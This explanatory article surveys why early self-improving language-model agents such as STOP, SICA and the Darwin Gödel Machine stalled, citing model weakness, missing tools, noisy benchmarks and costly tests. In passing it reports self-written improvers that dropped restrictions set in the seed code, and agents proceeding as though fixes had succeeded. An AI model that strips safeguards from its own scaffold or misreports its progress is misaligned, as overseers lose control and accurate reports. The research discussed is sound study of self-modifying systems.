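# Why early attempts at self-improving language model agents stalled

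## How a language model agent is meant to improve itself, and what counts as a stall

A self-improving agent is a program that changes part of itself, tests the result and continues from whichever version did better. Between 2023 and early 2025, developers and researchers built several of these agents around large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. They hoped the gains would compound, since an agent that gets better at writing code should also get better at rewriting its own. Most of the agents improved for a few rounds and then stopped, and some never improved at all.

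### The parts of an agent

A language model is a program that continues text. It reads and writes tokens, units that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Given some text, it produces a likely next token, appends it and repeats until the answer is complete. The token it produces depends on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training. Large models have billions of them. By itself, the model can't open a file or run a program, and nothing carries over from one call to the next.

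A developer makes an agent by putting a loop around a language model, called the base model. An ordinary program, the scaffold, runs the loop: it builds the prompt (the text that goes into the model), reads the answer, acts on it and decides whether to call the model again. Many recent writers call the scaffold a "harness", and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the definition "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness". *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, draws the line at the loop, counting a model in a loop with tools and memory as an agent but not a single call to the same model.

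A tool is a program that the agent can call, such as a file editor, a terminal or a web search. The scaffold lists the available tools in the prompt, and the model writes a request in an agreed format. The scaffold then runs the tool and adds the output to the prompt for the next model call. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) started their agent, SICA, with tools for opening, closing and overwriting files, running terminal commands, and doing simple arithmetic.

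All of this has to fit in the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at once. Text outside the window has no influence on the next token. SICA's window holds the agent's instructions and tool documentation, then the problem statement, open files and a directory tree, and then a growing record of the model's reasoning, tool calls and their results.

### One round of the loop

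A self-improvement loop applies this machinery to the agent itself. Suppose an agent fixes software bugs, and its logs show that it often runs out of time because it can only change a file by rewriting the whole thing.

At the start of the round, the model receives the logs, the agent's code and a request for one improvement. It proposes a tool that replaces a few lines of a file and leaves the rest alone. (SICA started with whole-file overwriting and wrote itself editing tools of roughly this sort.) The agent then edits its own scaffold to add the tool and describes it in the prompt. There are now two agents, identical except for the change.

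The new agent then takes a test, usually a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring. A utility function turns the outcome into one number. SICA's utility function combined accuracy, cost and speed:

U = 0.5 × accuracy + 0.25 × (1 − cost / 10 dollars) + 0.25 × (1 − time / 300 seconds)

Cost and time are measured per problem, the fraction for each is capped at 1, and a run that hits the time limit loses half its score. An agent that solves half its problems, at an average of 2 dollars and 150 seconds each, gets 0.25 for accuracy, 0.20 for cost and 0.125 for time, for a total of 0.575. If a change raises accuracy to 60% but also raises the averages to 4 dollars and 240 seconds, the new agent gets 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.50. Under this utility function, the new agent is worse than the old one even though it solves more problems.

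The last step is selection. SICA uses the highest-scoring version so far to run the next round, even if that version is many rounds old. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) draws the next parent at random from an archive, with odds that favour versions with high scores and few descendants. The selected agent then starts the loop again by reading its own logs.

The scheme assumes that the agent that does best on the test is also the best at carrying out the next improvement. Zhang and colleagues state this assumption and chose coding benchmarks because of it, reasoning that modifying an agent is itself a coding task. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, warn that an improver that does better on ordinary tasks need not do better at improving itself. There is some evidence for this from SICA, where Robeyns and colleagues report that small,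 cheap models can solve many of the benchmark tasks but that improving the agent takes a powerful one. The two skills overlap but are not the same, so a rising test score is weaker evidence of a working loop than it appears to be.

### Four things an agent can change

The changes called "self-improvement" vary widely in how long they last, and Chen and colleagues sort the literature partly by this difference. For the early agents, it helps to distinguish four levels.

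An agent can improve its current answer by having the model write a draft, criticise it and revise it, as in the 2023 methods Self-Refine and Reflexion. The improvement disappears when the task ends.

The agent can also add to a store of skills and tools by saving programs that worked, so that later runs can load them. It gains abilities this way, but the system that produces them doesn't change.

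A deeper change is to the scaffold code, which consists of the prompts, the tool definitions, and the rules for when to retry or stop. The scaffold is a set of text files that the agent can open and edit like any others, so it is close to literally true that the agent rewrites itself.

Finally, an agent can change the weights of its base model by training it, for instance on the model's own past solutions after filtering out the wrong ones. The change persists in every later call, whatever scaffold surrounds the model.

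The best-known early attempts worked on answers, skills and scaffolds:

- March 2023: Auto-GPT, an open-source program by Toran Bruce Richards, worked through a user's goal step by step with GPT-4 (answers, plus stored notes).
- March 2023: BabyAGI, by Yohei Nakajima, kept a task list and let the model extend and reorder it (answers, plus stored results).
- May 2023: *Voyager*, by Wang, Xie and colleagues, played the video game Minecraft and saved its working programs in a library (skills).
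- October 2023: STOP, by Zelikman and colleagues, applied a short code-improving program to its own code (scaffold).
- October 2024: *Gödel Agent*, by Yin, Wang and colleagues, rewrote its own code in memory while running (scaffold).
- April 2025: SICA, by Robeyns and colleagues, edited its full codebase between benchmark runs (scaffold).
- 2025: Darwin Gödel Machine, by Zhang and colleagues, did the same with a branching archive of agents (scaffold).

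Auto-GPT and BabyAGI were precursors of self-improving agents more than examples of them. The feature list in Auto-GPT's own documentation from spring 2023 includes web access, memory management and file storage, but doesn't mention the program rewriting itself. IBM's *What is AutoGPT?* describes it as breaking a goal into subtasks and automating them. BabyAGI, according to Belcic and Stryker's *What is BabyAGI?*, ran a cycle of creating, executing and prioritizing tasks, with a database of past results as its memory. Its creator, Nakajima, a venture capitalist, modelled the cycle on his own working day, according to Fast Company Middle East. A "self-building" agent became his stated aim only in a later version. When these programs got stuck repeating themselves in 2023, their task loops were failing, which is related to the failure of self-improvement loops but isn't the same thing.

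None of the seven systems changed the weights of its base model. This was partly because some had no access to them. Voyager, for example, used GPT-4 over the internet and could not change its weights. It was also because training takes so much computing power. Zhang and colleagues say that an agent could in principle rewrite its own training scripts, but they leave this to future work for that reason. Because STOP does not change the weights of its language model, Zelikman and colleagues say it "is not full recursive self-improvement".

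Even among agents that edit scaffolds there is a question of how much of the improving machinery the agent can reach. Yin and colleagues put this formally. Let π be an agent's policy, meaning the way it solves tasks, and let I be the procedure that updates the policy. In the less ambitious designs the update procedure never changes:

πₜ₊₁ = I(πₜ, rₜ)

Here rₜ is the score after round t. In their Gödel Agent the update procedure rewrites itself along with the policy, guided by a goal g:

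(πₜ₊₁, Iₜ₊₁) = Iₜ(πₜ, Iₜ, rₜ, g)

If an agent's ability to improve itself stays fixed, it may get better at its tasks, but its gains won't compound. Later systems can change only part of the process that improves them. The Darwin Gödel Machine can edit the agent that writes the edits, but not the code that keeps the archive of past agents and picks which ones to modify next.

### From proof to testing

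The idea of a self-improving machine is much older than language models. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician Good (1966) imagined a machine that outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. He argued, in a passage quoted in the later essay *Technological Singularity*, that since designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good had no procedure for telling whether a new design was better.

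*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that can rewrite its own code. It starts with a program for acting in its environment, a second program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, what is known of the environment, and a utility function, usually the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life. The proof searcher tests candidate rewrites, trying to prove for each that making it now yields higher utility than leaving the code alone. When it finds a valid proof, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher too.

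Each rewrite is compared with leaving the code alone, which means continuing to search, so the value of leaving it alone already includes every better rewrite the search might find later. A rewrite that passes is therefore the best available move given the axioms and resources, and the machine can't give up a larger gain later by taking a small one now.

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine must ignore any change it cannot prove useful. Gödel's incompleteness theorem guarantees that a consistent formal system containing arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and Schmidhuber accepts that the machine will miss some useful rewrites for this reason. Time and memory limit a real machine more tightly, because a proof that takes too long to find is no help. Zhang and colleagues consider it impossible in practice to prove that a change is useful without restrictive assumptions. They give the example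 of a new testing tool, which seems obviously useful to a coding agent but may confuse it if the tool suits a different setup. Nobody can derive the tool's effect from axioms about a language model, so the only way to find out is to run the agent.

Language model agents tested changes to themselves instead of proving that the changes were improvements. Testing made self-modification feasible for a small team to build, but it gave up the guarantee that proof provided, because a bad change can pass a test.

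### When a loop stalls

A self-improvement loop has stalled when further rounds bring no lasting gain on tasks the agent was not tuned on. A gain on the tuning tasks may only mean that the agent has learned the quirks of those tasks. The gain must also last because scores vary widely between rounds. SICA's accuracy on one set of 50 software problems went from 44% to 27% to 53% in three successive rounds, so one good or bad round is weak evidence.

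A toy model shows how a stall can come about. It is an illustration only, and its numbers come from no experiment. Suppose that a proposed change helps with probability p, adding g points to the agent's true performance, and harms with probability q, costing h points. Otherwise it makes no difference. The check at the end of the round accepts helpful changes at rate s and harmful ones at rate f. Then:

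expected gain per round = p·s·g − q·f·h

If p = 0.2, q = 0.5, g = h = 5 and s = 0.9, then one proposal in five is good, half are bad, and the check accepts 90% of the good ones. Each accepted good change adds 5 points, and each accepted bad change subtracts 5. If the check accepts a tenth of the bad changes (f = 0.1), the expected gain is 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65 points per round, or 13 points over twenty rounds. If it accepts half of them (f = 0.5), the expected change is 0.90 − 1.25 = −0.35 points per round, or a loss of 7 points over twenty rounds, even though the same model produces the same proposals. The break-even value of f is 0.36.

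A loop with a perfect check can still stall. Because f is zero, it never gets worse in expectation, but it barely improves if p, s or g is close to zero. The Gödel machine is the extreme case. Its f is zero because it relies on valid proofs from true axioms, but its s is tiny because those proofs are so hard to find.

Even a well-designed check can have a high f if the test is small. On 50 tasks, the score of an agent that solves about 44% of them has a standard error of up to 7 points from chance alone, and the difference between two such agents' scores has a standard error of up to 10 points. With that much noise, a change that makes an agent 5 points worse still looks like an improvement about 31% of the time, and a change that makes it 5 points better looks like an improvement only about 69% of the time. With s = 0.69, f = 0.31 and everything else as before, the formula gives an expected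 gain slightly below zero. With 500 tasks, the expected gain would be about +0.8.

The formula treats p as constant, but in real loops p falls as the easy improvements run out. It might also rise after a change that makes the agent better at coding, which is the compounding people hoped for. The formula also leaves out archives, which let a loop return to an older version after a bad change. Its terms are still useful for separating the constraints that the early attempts ran into.

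| Constraint | Effect on the terms | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Base model too weak to improve code | p and g fall, q rises | Few edits help, and many break something |
| Missing tools | p and g fall | The agent can't carry out a good idea, or manages only a small version of it |
| Hallucinated steps | q rises, sometimes f too | An edit rests on something the model made up, such as a function that doesn't exist; an invented test result also gets past the check |
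| Unreliable self-checking | f rises, s falls | The model approves bad changes and rejects good ones |
| Dead ends | p drops towards zero | Later attempts repeat earlier ones or start from a version with no route upwards |
| Small context window | p falls, q rises | Relevant code or past results fall outside the window, so edits clash with them |
| Fixed weights | g shrinks over time | A better scaffold can only draw out what the base model is capable of |
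| Costly tests | f rises, s falls | Developers can afford fewer tasks per test, and fewer rounds |
| Too few new ideas | p falls over time | The model keeps proposing variations on changes it has already tried |

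## Models too weak to improve their own code

When an agent edits its own scaffold, the base model writes every edit, so the simplest explanation for a stall is that the model isn't a good enough programmer. Testing this requires running the same scaffold on several models, and STOP is the clearest early experiment of this kind. Zelikman and colleagues ran it on GPT-4, its cheaper predecessor GPT-3.5, and Mistral's open model Mixtral. Scores rose with GPT-4 and fell with the other two.

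### How STOP rewrites itself

The scaffold in STOP is an improver, a program that takes a solution to some task and tries to return a better one:

s′ = I(u, s, L)

The existing solution s is a piece of Python code, u is the utility function that scores it, and L is the language model. Zelikman and colleagues wrote a simple first improver, the seed, by hand. It shows the model the solution and the main parts of the utility function's source code, asks for improved versions, scores them and returns the best one. When they described the utility function in plain English instead of showing its source code, the model proposed non-trivial changes less often.

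The improver needs a score of its own. STOP gets one by trying the improver on a set D of tasks and averaging the results. This average is the meta-utility:

û(I) = (1/|D|) × Σ u(I(u, s, L)), over all tasks (u, s) in D

Since the improver is itself Python code and the meta-utility is itself a utility function, the improver can work on its own code:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

In the first round, the seed improver prompts the model for better versions of the seed's code. It scores each version by how well that version improves programs for the tasks in D, and the highest-scoring version becomes I₁. In the next round, I₁ improves its own code in the same way, using whatever search strategy the model has written into it. The model has no access to the tasks in D while it rewrites the improver, so it can't simply put their answers into the code.

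Unlike SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine, STOP keeps only one improver at a time and cannot return to an earlier one. If a round makes the improver worse, the worse version has to carry out the next round.

### The parity test

The main test uses a problem called learning parity with noise. Each string of 10 bits is labelled 1 if it has an odd number of ones in the same secret subset of positions and 0 otherwise, but a few of the labels are wrong. A program gets 100 labelled strings and has to predict the labels of 20 new ones within two seconds. For long strings, researchers believe that no program can do this in a reasonable time. With 10 bits there are only 1,024 subsets, so a program can try them all and keep the one that fits the labels best. Zelikman and colleagues chose the problem because it is difficult, quick to score and fairly obscure. Solutions to better-known problems are common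 online, so a model may have seen them in training.

The self-improvement loop ran five times with GPT-4 and 25 times each with the smaller models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, and the resulting improvers were scored on fresh instances of the problem. The mean score rose over one to three rounds with GPT-4 but fell with the smaller models. Only three of the 25 GPT-3.5 runs (12%) ended up at least 3% better than they started. With so few runs, the true share could be anywhere from about 4% to 30%.

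A self-written improver might do better than the seed just because it uses more of its budget of model calls. Two GPT-4 baselines help estimate this effect. A single untested attempt at improvement scored 57.7% counting only code that ran, and 49.6% counting crashes as failures. A greedy improver, which uses the whole budget and keeps building on the best version so far, scored 64.2%. The seed scored 61%, so using the full budget this way gained about three points.

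The experiment was expensive for its size. Each round took about 3,000 GPT-4 calls per run, or about 45,000 for five runs of three rounds.

In one longer run, the model first changed the improver to vary the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is, and then added a rule for stopping early. In the seventh round, it made the improver switch between high-temperature phases to find new ideas and low-temperature phases to refine old ones. Zelikman and colleagues note that this late change was unusual, since changes mostly got smaller and less creative from round to round.

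### Does the improvement carry over to other tasks?

An improver that does well on parity might do badly on everything else. Zelikman and colleagues prove a bound on this risk for the case where the training tasks are a random sample of the tasks that matter. With n training tasks, and with probability at least 1 − δ, every improver of up to l characters has a training score within ε of its true average, where

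ε = √((l × ln|Σ| + ln(1/δ)) / n)

and |Σ| is the number of different characters available. For an improver of 2,000 characters and an alphabet of 100, guaranteeing a gap of at most 10 points takes more than 900,000 tasks. The parity experiment used five copies of one task. The bound is a worst case and real programs may generalise far better than it guarantees, but the only way to find out is to try.

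The researchers gave five new tasks to a well-performing improver from the fourth round of a GPT-4 run, without any further self-improvement. For each task, they compared the starting program with the versions produced by the seed improver and the self-written improver.

| Task | Starting program | After the seed improver | After the self-written improver | Lead over the seed, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
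| 3SAT | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% | 53.9 |
| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% | 22.4 |
| Maxcut | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% | 15.5 |
| String grid distance (from a programming contest) | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% | 12.4 |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% | 1.5 |

The self-written improver beat the seed on all five tasks, though by only 1.5 points on the assignment problem. The largest gain was on 3SAT, where a program has to find true-or-false values for a set of variables that satisfy a long list of conditions. In another task, maxcut, the program splits a network into two groups so that the links between them have as much total weight as possible.

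The improver is fairly simple. It samples candidates from the model at three different temperatures, stores the scores of programs it has already tested and returns the best one. Nothing in it is specific to parity, which helps explain why it transfers to other tasks. The table covers only one improver, which the researchers picked because it had done well, so an average one might transfer less well.

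### What went wrong with the weaker models

Zelikman and colleagues describe GPT-3.5's ideas as reasonable and creative. They included genetic algorithms, which keep a population of candidate programs and repeatedly alter and combine the best ones. But the code it wrote to implement its ideas was often too simple or plainly wrong.

Some of GPT-3.5's improvers did not harm the task programs but broke the improver itself. One strategy replaced strings at random, with a small probability for each line. If that probability were 2% (an illustrative figure), a five-line program would remain unchanged 90% of the time, but a 40-line improver only 45% of the time. The meta-utility may not reflect this problem, because it tests an improver on the tasks, where the programs may be short. The damage appears one round later, when the improver edits its own, longer code.

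Other runs got stuck on an improver that did nothing. If most of the proposed changes make things worse, then a version that returns its input unchanged can look like the best of the batch. Such an improver satisfies I(u, s, L) = s for every task, including the task of improving itself. The update rule then gives

Iₜ₊₁ = Iₜ(û, Iₜ, L) = Iₜ

and every later round returns the same program. The model had not intended to write an improver like this. It came out of faulty code, and selection preserved it because the alternatives were worse.

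Mixtral's scores also declined, but more slowly than those of GPT-3.5. The model was bad at improving the parity programs, and its changes to the improver were small and mostly harmless, such as rewording the prompt, adding documentation or storing results for reuse. In the expected-gain formula, GPT-3.5 had a high q, while Mixtral had a g close to zero.

GPT-4 made some of the same mistakes. Many of its genetic algorithms could not have worked, because they altered programs by changing random characters or by joining the first half of one program to the second half of another. One of its search procedures replaced round brackets with square ones and then checked whether the program had improved. These mistakes do little harm if the same batch also contains a good improver, because the utility function will select the good one, but the weaker models produced good improvers much less often.

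With the seed improver, GPT-3.5 initially scored 65% on parity, against 61% for GPT-4. Zelikman and colleagues attribute this mainly to GPT-4's more complicated solutions, which often ran out of time. One kind trained a neural network for a thousand rounds, although the time limit was two seconds. GPT-3.5's simpler programs finished in time. But rewriting an improver involves several parts that have to work together, and a solution that is too simple fails. Robeyns and colleagues saw the same split with small models in SICA.

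A capable model does not protect against a faulty utility function. The first version of the parity score counted the matches between predictions and true labels and divided by the number of test strings. Some self-improved code returned its predictions in an array of a different shape, which produced an "accuracy" of more than 1000%. The likely cause is a rule in NumPy, the Python library that did the comparison. If the 20 predictions form a column and the 20 labels form a row, NumPy compares every prediction with every label, for a total of 400 comparisons. Random guessing then produces about 200 matches, which divided by 20 gives 10, or 1000%. A later version of the scoring code puts both arrays into the same shape before comparing them. Later versions of the improver also sometimes dropped restrictions from the seed.

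### Repeating the experiment

The GPT-4 result can no longer be reproduced through OpenAI's standard service. STOP used gpt-4-0314, which OpenAI shut down on 26 March 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page. Reports that GPT-4 left the service in October 2026 refer to the remaining versions, which OpenAI had scheduled for shutdown on 23 October. By November, OpenAI no longer listed them among upcoming shutdowns. The GPT-3.5 version used in the experiment left the service in September 2024.

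Mixtral, one of the two models that got worse, is the only one of the three still available to most people, because anyone can download its weights. In some cases developers may be able to arrange dedicated access to a model after its shutdown. STOP's code is public, so someone could run the loop on a current model, but that would be a new experiment and would not confirm the old one.

### The same scaffold on other models

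STOP compares three models, mostly on one small problem. Other researchers have since varied the model in quite different scaffolds.

*Agents of Change* (Belle, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) tested agents against a conventional search program in Settlers of Catan, a board game in which players collect and trade resources and the first to reach 10 victory points wins. In one version, the same language model chose the moves and rewrote the prompt that guided them. It had ten rounds to improve the prompt and could look at the results of earlier games, read files and search the web. The researchers then tested the highest-scoring prompt in ten games on the full board.

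With a basic prompt, Claude 3.7 averaged 3.7 points, and GPT-4o and Mistral Large averaged 3.6 each. With the prompts they had written for themselves, Claude reached 7.2 points (a gain of 95%), GPT-4o 4.4 (22%) and Mistral 3.7 (3%). As with STOP, a model's starting score did not predict how much it would gain.

Belle and colleagues blame Mistral's result on superficial revisions that reacted to the last few games. Its prompt also changed much less in length than the other two models' prompts, by about 14% compared with 53%. Mistral may also have been bad at following good advice, which would have hurt its score because each model had to play with the prompt it had written. When the researchers tried a prompt with strategic guidance written by people, Claude's score rose to 4.1 and GPT-4o's to 3.8, but Mistral's fell to 2.5. Some of this is luck, since each score comes from ten games, but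 a model that does worse with expert advice may not benefit much from its own advice either.

In the same study, each model also wrote a Catan-playing program from a blank file. The reported gains over a player that moves at random are 40% for Claude, 36% for GPT-4o and 34% for Mistral. But the main results give the random player 2.34 points and the three programs 2.80, 2.73 and 2.67, which are gains of only 20%, 17% and 14%. (The published percentages would be right if the random player had scored 2.0.) The appendix gives the same programs 6.1, 4.5 and 4.0 points, or gains of 161%, 92% and 71%. Claude comes first and Mistral last in every version, but the scores are too inconsistent to show how much the choice of model matters.

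Small models have also struggled to write better prompts for school mathematics. *Revisiting OPRO* (Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr, 2024) tested a method in which, in each of 100 rounds, a model sees its 20 best instructions so far with their scores and writes eight new ones. This is simpler than STOP because the procedure that generates the instructions never changes. The table compares the results with those of "Let's think step by step", a prompt that people had already found to work well.

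| Study | Model | With the fixed prompt | With the prompt from the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belle and colleagues, Catan points | Claude 3.7 | 3.7 | 7.2 |
| | GPT-4o | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| | Mistral Large | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr, maths problems solved | Gemini-Pro | 71.3% | 76.9% |
| | Llama-2-70b | 39.4% | 28.0% |
| | Mistral 7B | 37.5% | 32.1% |
| | Llama-2-13b | 32.8% | 31.2% |
| | Llama-2-7b | 24.3% | 29.8% |

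Gemini-Pro, the only large commercial model in the test, improved on the standard prompt. Three of the four smaller models did not, although the difference for Llama-2-13b is small enough to be due to chance. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers prompted Llama-2-13b for a pair of numbers that would lower a function's value. Its response included a claim that it had tried a standard optimization method without success and a request for help finding a better pair.

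The Llama results, however, don't follow model size. The smallest model gained 5.5 points and the largest lost 11, although the loop had settled on the same instruction for both, "The correlation is present". That sentence has no obvious connection to school mathematics. An instruction that helps one model can hurt another, and a loop with a weak model may find one that works without any understanding of why.

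*Live-SWE-agent* (2025) lets a simple software repair agent write its own tools while it works on a problem, and compares it with the original agent on the same 50 problems. Some weaker models solved fewer problems when they wrote their own tools, and the more powerful models gained more. The paper suggests that weaker models lack the high-level reasoning needed to come up with useful tools. This is a good comparison because it measures each model against itself, whereas a ranking of final scores would mix up a model's gain from self-improvement with its initial ability.

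*Bayesian-Agent* (2026) describes a system that revises an agent's written skills based on how well they have worked. On 40 tasks with the same scaffold, accuracy was 45% for a small Qwen model, 55% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 70% for the stronger DeepSeek V4 Pro. This may show that better models revise their skills better, or only that they solve more tasks. A larger Qwen model did not fit this pattern, mostly because it failed to write the required output files.

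*SEAGym* (2026), an environment for testing agents that change themselves, reports similar failures after applying one update process to agents running on different models. With GLM, some agents reasoned at length but never opened the instructions file or wrote an answer. One sent 28 messages while researching proteins but never created the file the task asked for. With DeepSeek, agents wrote code to check their answers, but the code contained the same wrong assumptions as the answers. The update process changed different parts of the scaffold for different models. A model can thus be too weak for a self-improvement loop for reasons that have little to do with its programming ability.

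### A threshold or a slope

STOP can be read as evidence that self-improvement needs a minimum level of ability, which GPT-4 had and GPT-3.5 lacked. Zelikman and colleagues suggest that part of the gap may be due to emergent abilities, skills that seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. They also cite a paper on whether such abilities are a mirage. Three models are too few to settle the matter, because one improving and two getting worse fits a gradual increase in ability as well as it fits a sudden one.

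The later studies suggest that the benefit of self-improvement rises gradually with model ability. In Catan, GPT-4o's gain falls between those of Mistral and Claude, and in *Live-SWE-agent* the benefit goes from negative to positive and then keeps growing as the models get stronger. This gradual rise will still look like a threshold to anyone running a self-improvement loop, because small average losses or gains accumulate over the rounds. Two models of nearly the same ability can therefore end up far apart after several rounds if one's changes are slightly harmful on average and the other's are slightly helpful.

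Small differences in coding ability matter more in longer programs. Suppose a model gets each line right with a fixed probability, errors are independent, and one wrong line ruins the program. At 95% per line, a 50-line improver works about 8% of the time. At 98% it works 36% of the time, and at 99.5% it works 78% of the time. These numbers are only illustrative, since real models can test and repair their code, but a model that is slightly worse at short pieces of code can be much worse at rewriting an improver.

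The break-even point also depends on the scaffold. Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr tried four wordings of the prompt asking Llama-2-13b to write new instructions, and its final accuracy ranged from 10% to 31%. In *Bayesian-Agent*, with a version of the system that repairs failed tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 80% and Flash 70% in one scaffold, but in Anthropic's Claude Code the cheaper Flash scored 87.5% and Pro 75%. The second gap is five tasks out of 40, and the paper warns against concluding that Flash is the better model.

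A bigger budget might make up for some of a model's weakness, as Zelikman and colleagues suggest. If 12% of GPT-3.5 runs produce a real improvement, then ten independent runs have a 72% chance of producing at least one. A scaffold could make progress by running all ten and keeping the best, but this would cost ten times as much and require a test good enough to tell a real improvement from a lucky score. Even a simple rule for going back to the last good version should have turned much of GPT-3.5's decline into a stall.

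This makes it risky to say whether a given model is capable of self-improvement. In 2024, Zelikman and colleagues thought it unlikely that STOP would work consistently with any open model of the time. Two years later, the repair version of *Bayesian-Agent* raised the scores of both open-weight DeepSeek V4 models in all three scaffolds tested. But revising written skills is easier than rewriting the program that does the revising, so this doesn't show that either model could make STOP work consistently.

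## Missing tools

A model that programs well can still fail to improve itself if its scaffold gives it no practical way to change a file. A self-improving agent uses the same tools to do its tasks and to rewrite its own code, so an agent with a clumsy editor fixes fewer bugs in other people's programs and has more trouble writing itself a better editor.

### What it costs to change a few lines

In an example from *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024), an agent fixes a bug by replacing lines 404 to 407 of a 3,093-line file. If the agent could only overwrite whole files, the model would have to write out all the other lines again, unchanged. The table compares the two methods using illustrative values: 10 tokens per line, a price of $15 per million tokens, 80 tokens per second, and a 99.99% chance that the model copies each line correctly.

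| | Overwriting the file | Replacing four lines |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens the model writes | about 31,000 | about 60 |
| Cost | 46 cents | 0.1 cents |
| Time | 6 minutes 27 seconds | under a second |
| Chance of an accidental change elsewhere | 27% | none |

At this speed, a single overwrite of this file would use up SICA's five-minute limit for a whole problem.

An agent with a terminal has other options, but they are awkward. The standard command sed can replace text in a file, although edits that span several lines are hard to get right. *Live-SWE-agent* points out that sed also reports success when the text to be replaced isn't there, so an agent may carry on as if it had fixed the bug.

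An agent that can only overwrite whole files can still get started. It can put a new tool in a new file, which requires writing only the tool itself. Getting the rest of the scaffold to use the tool takes more output, because the agent has to rewrite in full every existing file it changes.

### Building tools from a terminal

*From Language Models to Practical Self-Improving Computer Agents* (Sheng, 2024) started with little more than a GPT-4 model and access to a Windows terminal. A scaffold saved any Python code from the model's answer in a text file, ran any terminal commands and put their output in the next prompt. The instructions encouraged the model to make reusable programs for itself.

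Sheng first asked for a file viewer that could show a chosen range of lines, and then for a file editor. The second request listed the functions the editor should have, down to how it should treat line breaks. The agent wrote both programs and tested them on a short poem.

Sheng then cleared the message history and told the agent that the two programs existed. The agent ran them without arguments to see their instructions, then used the editor to save a third program, which searches a text file for the lines that best match a query. It had used one tool to build another, which is a very small example of the compounding that developers hoped for.

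The agent needed more help from Sheng to search the web. It wrote a program that queried Google's search service with an access key Sheng had supplied, but the first query failed because the service also required a search engine identifier. Only a person could create one, through Google's control panel, so the agent could not have solved the problem by programming alone. It explained the steps, Sheng followed them and gave it the identifier, and the program worked.

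For the last task, Sheng asked for a summary of an essay by the programmer Paul Graham and let the agent choose its tools. The agent wrote one program to collect links from Graham's website and another to fetch the text. It noticed that the links were broken and fixed them. The second program fetched only the opening of the essay, so the summary covered only that part.

These are selected case studies with shortened transcripts, and Sheng warns that they may be "cherry-picked" for having few errors. A human instructor set every task and specified most of the tools. Sheng doesn't report how many attempts failed or compare the agent's performance with and without its tools. The cases show that a GPT-4 model could write a file editor when asked, but not that it would have thought to write one itself or that the editor helped it solve more problems.

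### How much the interface changes a fixed model's score

Yang and colleagues measured the effect of tools directly by using the same version of GPT-4 as Sheng and varying the commands it could use. They tested it on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks from the SWE-bench benchmark. In each task, an agent has to resolve a real problem report from a popular Python project, and it succeeds if the project's own tests pass afterwards.

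The model solved 11.0% of the tasks with a Linux terminal and a worked demonstration in its prompt, and 18.0% with the interface the researchers designed. This interface lets the model search the project, view 100 lines of a file at a time and replace a range of lines with one command. It rejects an edit that contains a syntax error and otherwise shows the changed passage.

The paper reports a headline gain of 10.7 points rather than 7 because it compares the full interface with a terminal-only agent that had no demonstration and solved 7.3%. When neither agent has a demonstration, the gain is 9 points.

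The researchers also changed one part of the interface at a time:

| Change to the interface | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |
| Edit command without the syntax check | 15.0% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Search results one at a time | 12.0% |
| File viewer with 30 lines | 14.3% |
| File viewer with the whole file | 12.7% |
| All earlier output stays in the prompt | 15.0% |

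With 300 tasks, the difference between two of these scores has a standard error of about 3 points, so the smaller losses may be due to chance, but the 7.7-point loss without the edit command probably isn't. Claude 3 Opus scored 13.0% with the full interface, so in this experiment the editor mattered at least as much as the choice between two leading models.

The model did worse with a search tool that showed results one at a time than with no search commands at all. It tended to step through every result, which used up its budget or its context window. The tool worked as its designers intended, and people use similar tools in text editors. An agent that writes its own tools can make the same kind of design mistake, and testing whether the tool runs correctly won't reveal it.

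Even with the full interface, editing was difficult. At least one edit failed in 51.7% of runs on the full benchmark of 2,294 tasks. An edit attempt had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after one failure the chance fell to 57.2%. Yang and colleagues used another model to sort the unsolved SWE-bench Lite tasks by cause of failure, and it classified 23.4% of them as caused by a series of failed edits.

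### Fifteen rounds of SICA

SICA combined tool-building with a self-improvement loop. Its only file editor at first overwrote whole files, but Robeyns and colleagues also gave it sub-agents for coding, problem-solving and reasoning, each with its own context, and a tool for analysing the results of earlier versions. Another model, the overseer, checked every 30 seconds whether the agent was repeating work without making progress, and could send it a message or cancel its work. Most of the system ran on the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet of late 2024, and the reasoning sub-agent ran on OpenAI's o3-mini.

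SICA picks the version with the highest utility to write the next one, which isn't always the version that solves the most problems. Version 14 solved 53% of the SWE-bench tasks and version 12 only 44%. But version 12 has a slightly higher utility, 0.67 compared with 0.66, according to a rough calculation from the published averages that weights the four benchmarks equally and assumes no penalty for timeouts.

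Robeyns and colleagues publish the log of one round. A sub-agent first compared earlier versions, looked at their best and worst problems, and recommended a change. A coding sub-agent then wrote a tool for summarising edits. When a test of the new tool failed, the sub-agent corrected the test with an editing tool called diff_patch_edit. That tool was not in the starting set, so an earlier version of the agent had almost certainly written it.

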